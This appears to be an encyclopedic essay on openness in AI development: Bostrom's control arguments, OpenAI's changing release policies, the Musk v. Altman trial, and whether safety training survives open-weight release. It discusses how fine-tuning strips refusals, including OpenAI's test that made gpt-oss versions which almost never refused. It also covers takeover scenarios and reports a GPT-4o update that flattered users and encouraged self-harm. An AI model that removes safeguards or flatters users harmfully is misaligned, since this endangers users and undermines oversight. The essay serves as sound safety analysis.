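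Bostrom's stronger objection applies even if each AI is probably safe. Open development makes it easier for laboratories to use the same code, so their AIs may share the same control flaw, leaving no sound AI to restrain the others. For example, if ten AIs each have a 20% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all ten have one is about one in ten million if the flaws are independent, but 20% if the AIs are copies.

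Bostrom did not mention that the same arithmetic can also favor sharing one design. With ten independent designs, there is an 89% chance that at least one AI is flawed, compared with 20% for ten copies of one design. Sharing one well-tested design is therefore safer if a single uncontrolled AI is enough to cause a disaster, as it might be in a hard takeoff. Variety is safer only if sound AIs can contain a flawed one. The founders' argument depended on this second assumption, which also required the AIs to differ from one another. Their plan to share code made such differences less likely.

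AIs that are individually sound can also fail together. Bostrom's example was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Those programs were very simple, and more advanced AIs might interact in ways that are harder to foresee, or coordinate with each other better than humans can. Even if the AIs balanced one another for a time, one might make a breakthrough that ended the balance.

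Bostrom tried to state the strongest version of the founders' idea. In this version, many AIs have different goals, none can take over alone or in a coalition, and they compete to offer people good deals, as companies do. But companies operate under states that enforce the law. Without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs, he thought, the world might look more like seventeenth-century Europe, with people, like small principalities, hoping to ally themselves with the winning side.

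Bostrom added that if having several AIs did help with control, one developer could build them all and make sure they were equally capable. This would address a weakness in the founders' plan, which had no way to keep the AIs equal. But it would also give that developer the concentrated power the founders were trying to prevent, and its AIs might be even more alike than those built by separate developers.

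### What openness offers

Bostrom thought the best safety argument for openness was that it lets outsiders study the most advanced systems. Outsiders could help make those systems both more powerful and safer, but he suspected that they would help more with safety. A developer soon finds out if its AI is less capable than it hoped, because the AI fails at its tasks, but the developer can mistakenly believe that the AI is safe for much longer. Outsiders are less likely to share that optimism. He compared the situation to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous, in which the researchers doing the work and epidemiologists outside the field disagreed about whether it was wise.

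Outsiders might also be more willing to work on safety because they have less to gain from a more powerful product. But Bostrom noted that volunteers may prefer capability work, since it can be more fun and a better way to show off their skills. Letting outsiders in could even make an unusually altruistic laboratory's work less focused on safety. He warned in a footnote that most groups will probably think they are unusually altruistic, so this exception could easily become an excuse for secrecy.

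Openness about capabilities shows people what AI can do and how fast it is improving, so they can prepare and governments can see when to step in. A government could more easily nationalize a project if it could follow the project's progress, but public code would make nationalization harder by spreading the technology across many countries. Bostrom noted that knowing about rivals' capabilities could also make the race more dangerous, as in the 2013 model, though the later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues weakens this objection.

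Bostrom also thought that a commitment to share could reduce the pressure to race. If every developer expects to benefit fully from advanced AI whoever builds it first, none has much reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Early openness might help create that expectation by making sharing a custom that is hard to abandon. But it would also lead developers to share more advanced code later, which would again take away the leading developer's chance to pause for safety work.

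*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which cites Bostrom, argues that developers need some openness to build trust but that full openness is rarely necessary. Much of this openness doesn't require publishing code. The paper's suggestions include explaining release decisions, letting outsiders visit the laboratory and paying people to find flaws in a system.

### A verdict for each kind of openness

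Bostrom ended with separate verdicts instead of a single answer.

| Openness about | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Low cost early, dangerous near the end | A leader may lose the chance to pause |
| Data | Similar to code | Many data sets suit only one application, and some contain private information |
| Safety techniques | Good, unless they reveal too much else | More people can work on the control problem |
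| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | It builds trust and helps projects with widely shared aims |

The condition on safety techniques is harder to meet than it looks, because a method that makes an AI follow its designers' intentions more reliably usually makes it more useful too. Publishing the method can therefore also help a rival catch up.

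In 2020, Reddel recommended as much openness as possible about safety techniques, organizations' goals and the membership of ethics boards, and as little as possible about science, code, data and development tools. Bostrom was less strict about early research. He reasoned that if advanced AI was still far away, anything a laboratory published in 2016 would probably have spread by the final stage of development anyway. A project could therefore publish freely at first, enjoy the near-term benefits, and close its research when the danger became serious.

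This is close to the plan Sutskever had described privately in January 2016, and Bostrom identified a dilemma in it. One of the main reasons for openness was to keep any group from monopolizing advanced AI. But if a laboratory can stop publishing whenever it likes, its rivals and the public have no guarantee that it will still share when sharing matters most. Bostrom wrote that such reversible openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment". Making the openness irreversible would solve that problem, but the laboratory could then no longer withhold dangerous work to protect its lead.

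Early openness slightly weakens the dilemma because it permanently gives others some of a laboratory's knowledge. The laboratory can't take back what it has published. This matters most if the important discoveries come early, and very little if the outcome depends on the last few ideas or the largest computers.

It is also uncertain how easily a laboratory can change course. Bostrom pointed out that if going from closed to open is easier than the reverse, a cautious laboratory should start closed. Reddel extended this idea with a model in which earlier choices about openness shape later ones, and every kind of openness ends up locked at its maximum. But the model is biased towards openness from the start, and a laboratory with a valuable product to protect could face stronger pressure in the other direction.

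The dilemma applies to promises to publish, but developers can promise to share the benefits of AI in other ways. Bostrom suggested they could own stock in one another, set up joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate, perhaps with a neutral third party monitoring their progress. Companies can put some of these arrangements into binding contracts while keeping dangerous code secret.

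## How OpenAI became less open, 2016 to 2026

Bostrom had warned that a laboratory can't credibly promise to share its work if it is free to stop whenever it likes. OpenAI kept that freedom, and from 2019 it withheld a growing share of what went into its most capable models, at first citing safety and later competition as well. In 2025 it offered large language models for download again, though not its best ones. Musk sued the company over what it had become and lost, but there was no ruling on whether anyone had promised him openness.

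### Krakovna and Hoffman

In August 2016, Krakovna proposed a compromise for the leading AI companies. She thought papers and data were fairly safe to share, because it is hard to rebuild a working program from them. A neural network's results depend on finely tuned settings and on the computers its designers used, so even researchers who have the paper may fail to reproduce them. Publishing all the code for a human-level AI would be far more dangerous, because anyone with enough computing power could run it, and it might copy itself across the internet before anyone could shut it down.

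But she didn't want companies to withhold all their code. Researchers publish code to gain recognition and to let others check their results, so she thought total secrecy was impractical. She suggested publishing the objective function, the part of a program that defines its goal, and withholding the code that pursues that goal. People could then check whether the goal reflected society's values without being able to build the AI.

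That proposal depends on people being able to predict an AI's behavior from its objective, which they can hardly do for the models OpenAI later built. OpenAI trained its early language models to predict the next word in a text. Someone who knows this still can't tell whether the finished model will write good medical advice or convincing phishing emails. That depends on the model's weights, which neither Krakovna nor Bostrom listed as something to share or withhold.

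In the spring of 2017, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI was a mistake from the start. If OpenAI and DeepMind were doing work that led towards superintelligence, he wrote, OpenAI had made the situation worse by becoming a close competitor to DeepMind, which had previously been far enough ahead to take its time and check its work before doing anything dangerous. Now each team might skip safety work because it trusted itself more than the other. By publishing its results, OpenAI was also helping to create more competitors, some of whom might care less about safety.

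Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory's work was very relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he thought, sharing the research was better than not sharing it, but OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from people working directly on the control problem. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, had just made its largest grant ever to OpenAI in return for a seat on OpenAI's board. The grant was larger than the project's recent grants to four other safety organizations combined.

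Readers replied to Hoffman that DeepMind had no comfortable lead to lose, because Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious AI laboratories before OpenAI existed. One reader pointed out that other organizations, including DeepMind, had released far more code than OpenAI. Another thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done much more than OpenAI to start a race with Asia. Hoffman conceded that he might have overestimated DeepMind. This weakens his first argument but doesn't refute it, since another strong competitor can make a crowded race more dangerous.

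A reader also told him that Sutskever and Brockman had both said they would not release dangerous work. Hoffman called this "strategic ambiguity". He argued that OpenAI was making public promises that experts considered harmful, and that private reassurances mattered little compared with an organization's incentives.

OpenAI could answer the complaint about publishing by publishing less. But it would still be a competitor, and probably a stronger one, because it would no longer be helping its rivals.

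### The Charter of 2018

The danger of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) came up at an OpenAI staff meeting when Musk left in February 2018. KTVU's daily coverage of the 2026 trial, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, includes testimony about the meeting from Josh Achiam, who worked at OpenAI. Achiam testified that Musk seemed to want to build AGI very fast because he feared what someone else would do with it. When Achiam told him that this was unsafe, Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a golden trophy of a jackass, presented by Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival company Anthropic. Achiam was not a disinterested witness, since he owns a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million.

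Two months after the meeting, OpenAI published the *OpenAI charter*, a statement of principles meant to guide it until AGI arrived. Clark, who worked on policy for OpenAI, attached it to his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 18 April (Clark, 2018). OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". This made official and public what Sutskever had told Musk privately in January 2016. OpenAI also expected to put more weight on sharing research about safety, policy and standards.

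OpenAI also accepted the critics' main worry, that the last stage of development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Bostrom had suggested similar pledges to collaborate, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified and settle the details case by case. In the same document, OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which Hoffman had objected to.

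OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. By then it also had commercial reasons for secrecy, because it had decided in 2018 to create a for-profit subsidiary that could pay investors a return. But it did not invent the safety reason to suit the new business. In 2015 Altman had proposed a board to approve dangerous releases, and Sutskever's email came more than a year before the founders concluded that they needed billions of dollars.

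OpenAI changed its official documents too. From 2018, its annual tax returns no longer included the aim to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). In April 2020, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in a court filing, it amended its certificate of incorporation to say it would seek to "distribute" its technology, which can include selling access to it, instead of seeking to "open source" it.

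### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI first withheld a major model on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user gives it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Sutskever, Amodei, Clark and four colleagues wrote that they had trained it on text from 8 million web pages whose links Reddit users had approved of. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

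OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, some code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, and quoted its Charter's sentence about publishing less. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abusive posts and spam in bulk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could build a copy, but thought that withholding the weights would limit how many groups had such a model at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

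This was a small version of the pause that Alexander and Bostrom wanted a careful developer to be able to take, though the concern here was spam and fake news rather than superintelligence. From May, OpenAI called the approach a staged release. OpenAI also revised its parameter counts for the smaller versions, so its earlier posts list the same models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public | Other steps |
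|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs and part of the training text; larger versions shared with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Report on the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion, the full model | Final report |

In May, OpenAI explained how it decided when to release the next size. It considered how easily people could use the model to write coherent text, how much human help the model needed, the demand for good uses, and how soon others would build something similar. It released the 355-million version partly because many groups could already train an equivalent. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that of existing tools. The early critics had mostly compared publishing a dangerous AI with the AI not existing, a comparison that makes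 sense only for a developer well ahead of everyone else.

Many researchers objected to the decision. VentureBeat reported that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate OpenAI's results, and named François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, among the critics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticized it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai made the case for release because he thought that side had received little careful thought, though he didn't claim to know the right answer.

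The online magazine The Gradient published arguments for and against releasing the model. The article *OpenAI* urged the company to release it. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, by another writer, rejected the comparison with Photoshop, which people had also once feared as a tool for fakery. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media to learn what was true.

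OpenAI gained about six months by withholding the model's weights while publishing its method. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent computer-science graduates, released a model of the same size as the withheld one, which they had built from OpenAI's published description. The gap could be longer for a model that cost far more to train, because fewer people could afford to copy it.

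When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no sign that anyone had done it. This evidence was limited, because OpenAI could not watch what people did with downloaded copies, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also found that text from larger models was harder to distinguish from human writing. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded that staged releases and research partnerships were worth repeating, partly because they had helped it anticipate malicious uses.

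Krakovna had wanted companies to agree on joint guidelines for openness, and the episode did start a discussion of that kind. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, held a dinner with OpenAI about publication norms and published a summary. The discussion produced no binding rule, and each company continued to decide for itself how open to be.

Commercial motives explain little about why OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 and Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July, yet it released the full model in November. A company protecting a trade secret would probably have kept the model private. Publicity is a more plausible selfish motive, since journalists wrote a great deal about an AI supposedly too dangerous to release, but safety concerns better explain why OpenAI published its reasoning and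 then released the model.

### Selling access to GPT-3

OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, its next language model, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. In May 2020 it published a long paper describing the model's size, design and training data. In June it began selling access through a programming interface, through which customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's reply.

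OpenAI gave three reasons at the time for offering the model through an interface. Sales would pay for its research, few organizations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. Being able to cut off customers is a real safety advantage, as OpenAI found when it later caught state-backed hackers. But a company that wanted only to make money would have chosen the same arrangement, so the choice alone is little evidence of whether money or safety mattered more.

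That September, OpenAI gave Microsoft, its largest investor, an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which let Microsoft build the model into its own products. Selling one company special rights does nothing to prevent misuse, and it concentrates control of the technology, which the founders had set out to avoid.

OpenAI continued to release some weights. In September 2022, it published the weights and code of Whisper, a speech-to-text system. Safety and commercial considerations again favored the same choice, because a speech recognizer is less dangerous than a general language model and was far from the center of OpenAI's business.

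### GPT-4 and "We were wrong"

OpenAI stopped publishing its method as well when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report described the model's test results and risks at length but left out its size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons. Five years earlier, it had cited only safety and security as reasons for publishing less.

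Sutskever told The Verge that month that many companies wanted to build something like GPT-4, and that safety was not yet as important a reason for secrecy as competition, though he expected it to become more important. This is the best evidence of OpenAI's motives at any stage, because its chief scientist admitted to the less flattering motive.

Asked about OpenAI's earlier openness, Sutskever said, "We were wrong." He argued that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, it made no sense to open-source it, and that this would be obvious to everyone in a few years. His own view had changed less than that sounds, because he had already written in his January 2016 email that he expected OpenAI to become less open. He was rejecting Altman's public position, which Sutskever had never fully held in private.

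A leading AI developer that hides its methods from rivals may be protecting its profits, its time for safety testing, or both. One way to tell is by how it uses the time. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, which is roughly how Bostrom imagined a careful leader would use a lead. But secrecy about the training data made it harder for outsiders to look for flaws, and Bostrom considered outside scrutiny the best safety argument for openness.

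By March 2024, OpenAI was describing its contribution mainly in terms of access. It pointed out that hundreds of millions of people used the free version of its product every day, and that Albania was using its tools to prepare to join the European Union. This is the openness Sutskever had described in 2016, which meant sharing the benefits of AI but not the science. Such access spreads the benefits but does much less to spread power, since people who depend on a company's servers can use the model only on the company's terms.

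### Open weights again

In January 2025, Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the top priority. Less than two weeks before, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1 for download, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Altman also expected OpenAI to have a smaller lead than in earlier years.

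On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The smaller one could run on a good laptop. Anyone could alter either model or sell products based on it. In July, Altman had postponed the release to test the risks further, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. OpenAI wanted to help people who could not afford its services or needed to keep data on their own machines, and Altman said he wanted the world to build on American technology.

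The timing suggests that OpenAI returned to open weights more because of competition than because of any change in the safety argument. Capable Chinese models were already free to download, so OpenAI gained little by staying out of that market, and one more open model added less risk. OpenAI still kept its best work closed, including GPT-5, which it released two days later. In October 2025 it added to its open models with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that sort content according to rules the user writes.

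OpenAI's openness in 2025 also differed from what its founders had promised, which was to share papers and code. It released the finished weights of gpt-oss but not the training data or the full training method.

| Model | Method and findings | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Published | Partly released | Released over nine months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Published | Described but withheld | Withheld |
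| GPT-4 (2023) | Mostly withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Partly published | Withheld | Released |

Bostrom and Alexander had mainly worried that publishing would help a rival build a better AI. The gpt-oss release helps rivals less than the GPT-3 paper did, because they can't learn the full training method from the weights. But it gives a working model to people who could never have built one, so misuse becomes a larger part of the risk.

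In April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles. According to a comparison posted on index.vn, these replaced the 2018 Charter's commitments about OpenAI's own conduct with suggestions for the whole industry. If so, Hoffman's old complaint about relying on OpenAI's assurances is now somewhat stronger.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case in June and filed a larger one in federal court in August. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed many of his 26 claims, including one that OpenAI had broken an express contract. In October 2025 Musk dropped his claim that there had been an implied contract.

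Musk's main remaining claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use money for a particular charitable purpose. In March 2025 the judge called the existence of such a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she let the claim go to trial. She found the evidence unclear but noted that Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

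OpenAI had argued in its October 2025 filing that Musk's gifts carried no such conditions. Musk gave the money through charitable funds and Y Combinator, which took control of it before passing it on. OpenAI's tax returns reported no restricted gifts, and Musk had access to them but did not object. The only restrictions his lawyers could identify were OpenAI's own public statements of purpose, and every gift to a charity is subject to such statements. On this argument, OpenAI's public statement about open source was real, but a donor had no right to enforce it. That fits Bostrom's doubts about openness that a laboratory can reverse.

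Musk had stronger documentary evidence about the non-profit structure than about open source. His fraud claim, for example, rested on September 2017 messages in which Altman and Brockman were reported to favor staying a non-profit. The messages were not about publishing, and his case on openness depended more on the hedged wording of the 2015 certificate.

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, told the jury that OpenAI had stopped being open source and become a for-profit company for the benefit of the defendants and Microsoft, according to ABC7 News. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, answered that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The emails support Savitt on that point, because Musk had approved Sutskever's and Brockman's statements that some work might stay private. They don't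 settle whether OpenAI owed the public or its donors more openness than it delivered.

Musk testified that he had given his money, time and reputation because of the open-source and non-profit mission. Brockman testified that he had never heard Musk attach a condition to a contribution. According to KTVU's live report, Brockman also answered "No" when asked whether OpenAI had open-sourced any of its technology while Musk was there. Taken literally, that answer is wrong, because OpenAI released Gym, a free toolkit for training and comparing AI programs, in April 2016. Brockman may have been thinking of OpenAI's main models, or the report may have shortened the exchange.

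On 14 May, Molo returned to openness, arguing that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology or put safety first, as the founding charter required, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). These two duties can conflict. If the critics of 2015 were right, putting safety first would have required a laboratory to stop open-sourcing its most advanced work, and nobody at the trial had to say which duty took priority.

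Sarah Eddy, representing OpenAI, asked why Musk had started his AI company, xAI, as a for-profit business if he believed AGI had to come from an open-source non-profit. Brockman had already testified that Musk planned to develop AI at Tesla in secret. This evidence weakens Musk's claim to be a defender of openness, though xAI did release the weights of its Grok-1 model in March 2024, less than three weeks after he first sued.

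Eddy also defended removing the words "open source" from OpenAI's certificate, saying, in KTVU's paraphrase, that it was done to avoid speeding up competitors' progress. (KTVU dates the change to 2022, but OpenAI's filing quotes the amended certificate of April 2020.) That reason could rest on safety concerns like Bostrom's or on any software company's interest in profit.

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims, as the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). They did not decide whether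 Musk's gifts had created a trust, or whether open source was one of its terms.

On the day of the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he complained that the court had never ruled on the merits. Goldman reported that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because Musk's deadline for suing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Even if he won on that point, a court would still have to decide what OpenAI had promised.

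## Whether safeguards survive open release

In 2015 and 2016, the critics feared that careless people, like Scott Alexander's Dr. Amoral, would skip the safeguards. Safeguards then mostly meant time for testing or limits on what the AI could do. Developers now also train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block harmful questions and answers. The worry about open-weight models is that even if a developer adds these safeguards properly, someone else can remove them.

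Bostrom imagined a rival removing the safety mechanism from public code. With open weights, the rival also avoids the cost of training. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million training the largest version of Llama 2. Running it on a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents, which means far more people can misuse such a model than could have built it.

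Seger and colleagues also pointed out that tests before release may be of little use in predicting what happens afterwards, because other people can disable the safeguards or train the model to do harmful things it could not do before.

### No recall and no guaranteed repair

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released that August, because it has no way to replace or delete downloaded copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's downloads at more than 3 million a month.

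Websites that host models can take them down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, this stops many casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Some models are also released without a hosting website. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

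A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but nobody has to install it. People usually want updates to ordinary software because they make it work better. Seger and colleagues noted that a safety update to an AI model often takes something away, such as an image generator's ability to produce nudes. The users the update is meant to stop therefore have the least reason to install it.

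People with the weights and some technical skill can also undo a model's safety training. One reason is that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses a model's abilities without removing them, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally.

Users can also weaken this training by accident when they adapt a model for a harmless purpose. Such users are probably the closest modern equivalent of Dr. Amoral. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list this weakening among the main accident risks in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

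Researchers who try to make safety training harder to undo often report much more resistance than other researchers find. Casper and colleagues found that when outsiders attack these defences, the best have lasted only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one adjustment of the model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats that figure. These results are a good reason to be cautious about any defence that only its inventors have tested.

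### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If later training can only suppress knowledge, a developer might do better never to teach it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the text and the others after removing documents about biology that someone might use to make a weapon.

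Their filter had two stages. A list of keywords cleared more than 90% of the documents, and a small AI program that had learned from examples labeled by experts judged the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded everything the list had flagged, about 8% of the documents, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

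O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the dangerous topics and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text related to the dangerous topics, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

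This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive release, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. Adding a second safeguard after training helped, but no combination held up when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the information. O'Brien and colleagues replied that a person who can find the right text may not need the model much. That is reasonable for a model that only answers questions, but less so for one that can help carry out a long project.

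The researchers were also testing their own defence. They used models far weaker than the best of 2025 and measured factual knowledge rather than practical skill. Casper and O'Brien, who led the work, accepted in their later review that even thousands of steps might cost an attacker very little.

Newer work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data, which did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep than removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes. For the largest, filtering multiplied the computing power needed to learn medicine by 7,000.

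The effect of filtering is less clear when useful and harmful knowledge overlap, as in computer security, where learning to defend a network also teaches a good deal about attacking one. Casper and colleagues concluded that filtering can keep out knowledge of a whole scientific field but does little to change simpler tendencies, such as a readiness to comply with harmful requests. Filtering is therefore a limited answer to the critics of 2015, who feared an AI with the wrong goals more than one that knew too much biology.

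### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed completely. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they produced versions of gpt-oss that almost never refused a request, and made them as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

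OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models, which it had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in cybersecurity and on every in-house biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. On outside biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available for download.

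OpenAI's own researchers removed the refusals from gpt-oss, so the study does not show that the model's safeguards survive release. The company argued instead that the model would be safe enough without them. This argument is stronger than a promise that nobody will get past the safeguards, but it works only while models remain below the danger level. It also relies on OpenAI's judgment of its own product, and on nobody later finding a much better way to improve the model.

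Wallace and colleagues did not try to make the rival open models more dangerous in the same way, so they probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

OpenAI also tried filtering. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets when training gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without that cut. A model can learn a great deal from half of the material, so this result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. It also suggests that outsiders learn very little from a developer's statement that it filtered its training data unless the developer also says how much it removed.

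### Compared with what?

OpenAI's comparison with other open models is a marginal-risk argument, like the one it used in 2019 to justify releasing a larger version of GPT-2. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave the fullest version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). In their view, withholding a model protects nobody if the model only repeats facts about a disease that are on Wikipedia.

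They proposed that anyone assessing a danger should do six things:

- identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how;
- estimate the risk that exists without open models;
- describe the existing defences;
- look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
- consider how easily people could defend against the addition;
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They said the incomplete studies could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, but that this did not make the studies wrong.

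Their own results differed from one danger to another. They thought open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable added risk and no good defence. Casper and colleagues later reported that modified open-weight image models were the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. In this area at least, developers' loss of control over their safeguards has already led to harm.

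The 2024 judgment about software vulnerabilities has held up less well. It relied on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved, and by early 2026 AI agents were finding previously unknown flaws in software. Finding these flaws also helps defenders, so the judgment may still be correct, but the 2024 analysis is no longer enough to establish it.

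Kapoor and colleagues said their method could not account for dangers nobody had thought of, and they left out scenarios in which an AI takes over. Those scenarios were the main concern of Alexander and Bostrom, so a finding of low marginal risk for phishing or hacking does not address their argument.

Each release also changes the baseline for the next one. The January edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared this to a frog failing to notice the water heating up. If each of fifteen releases raises a risk by 5%, no single increase looks alarming, but together they roughly double the risk. The report proposed setting a limit on the total risk in advance. OpenAI measured gpt-oss against models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the next developer can measure its model against gpt-oss.

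The US government largely accepted the marginal-risk argument in July 2024. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and be ready to restrict access later.

This was a sensible reading of the evidence in 2024, when models had not shown the most serious dangers. But waiting for evidence works best when a mistake can be reversed. NTIA recognized that proof of a danger might come only after someone had released a model capable of it, and a restriction at that point would not remove the existing copies. Its best protection was to watch closed models, which usually reach new capabilities first, and to measure how long open models take to follow.

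### Safety research and the failures of closed models

Open weights also help AI safety researchers, though how much depends on the research. Seger and colleagues noted that researchers can usually test a model's answers through the developer's interface. Those studying how to change a model's behavior need to retrain it, and those studying its internal workings need nearly full access. In 2023 they thought researchers studying internal workings would gain little from the largest models, because their methods did not yet work on them. Since then, DeepSeek's R1 has allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

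Outside researchers also have reason to prefer models they can download, because companies regularly retire closed models and experiments on a retired model cannot be repeated. Some studies also need a model without safety filters, which most companies will not provide.

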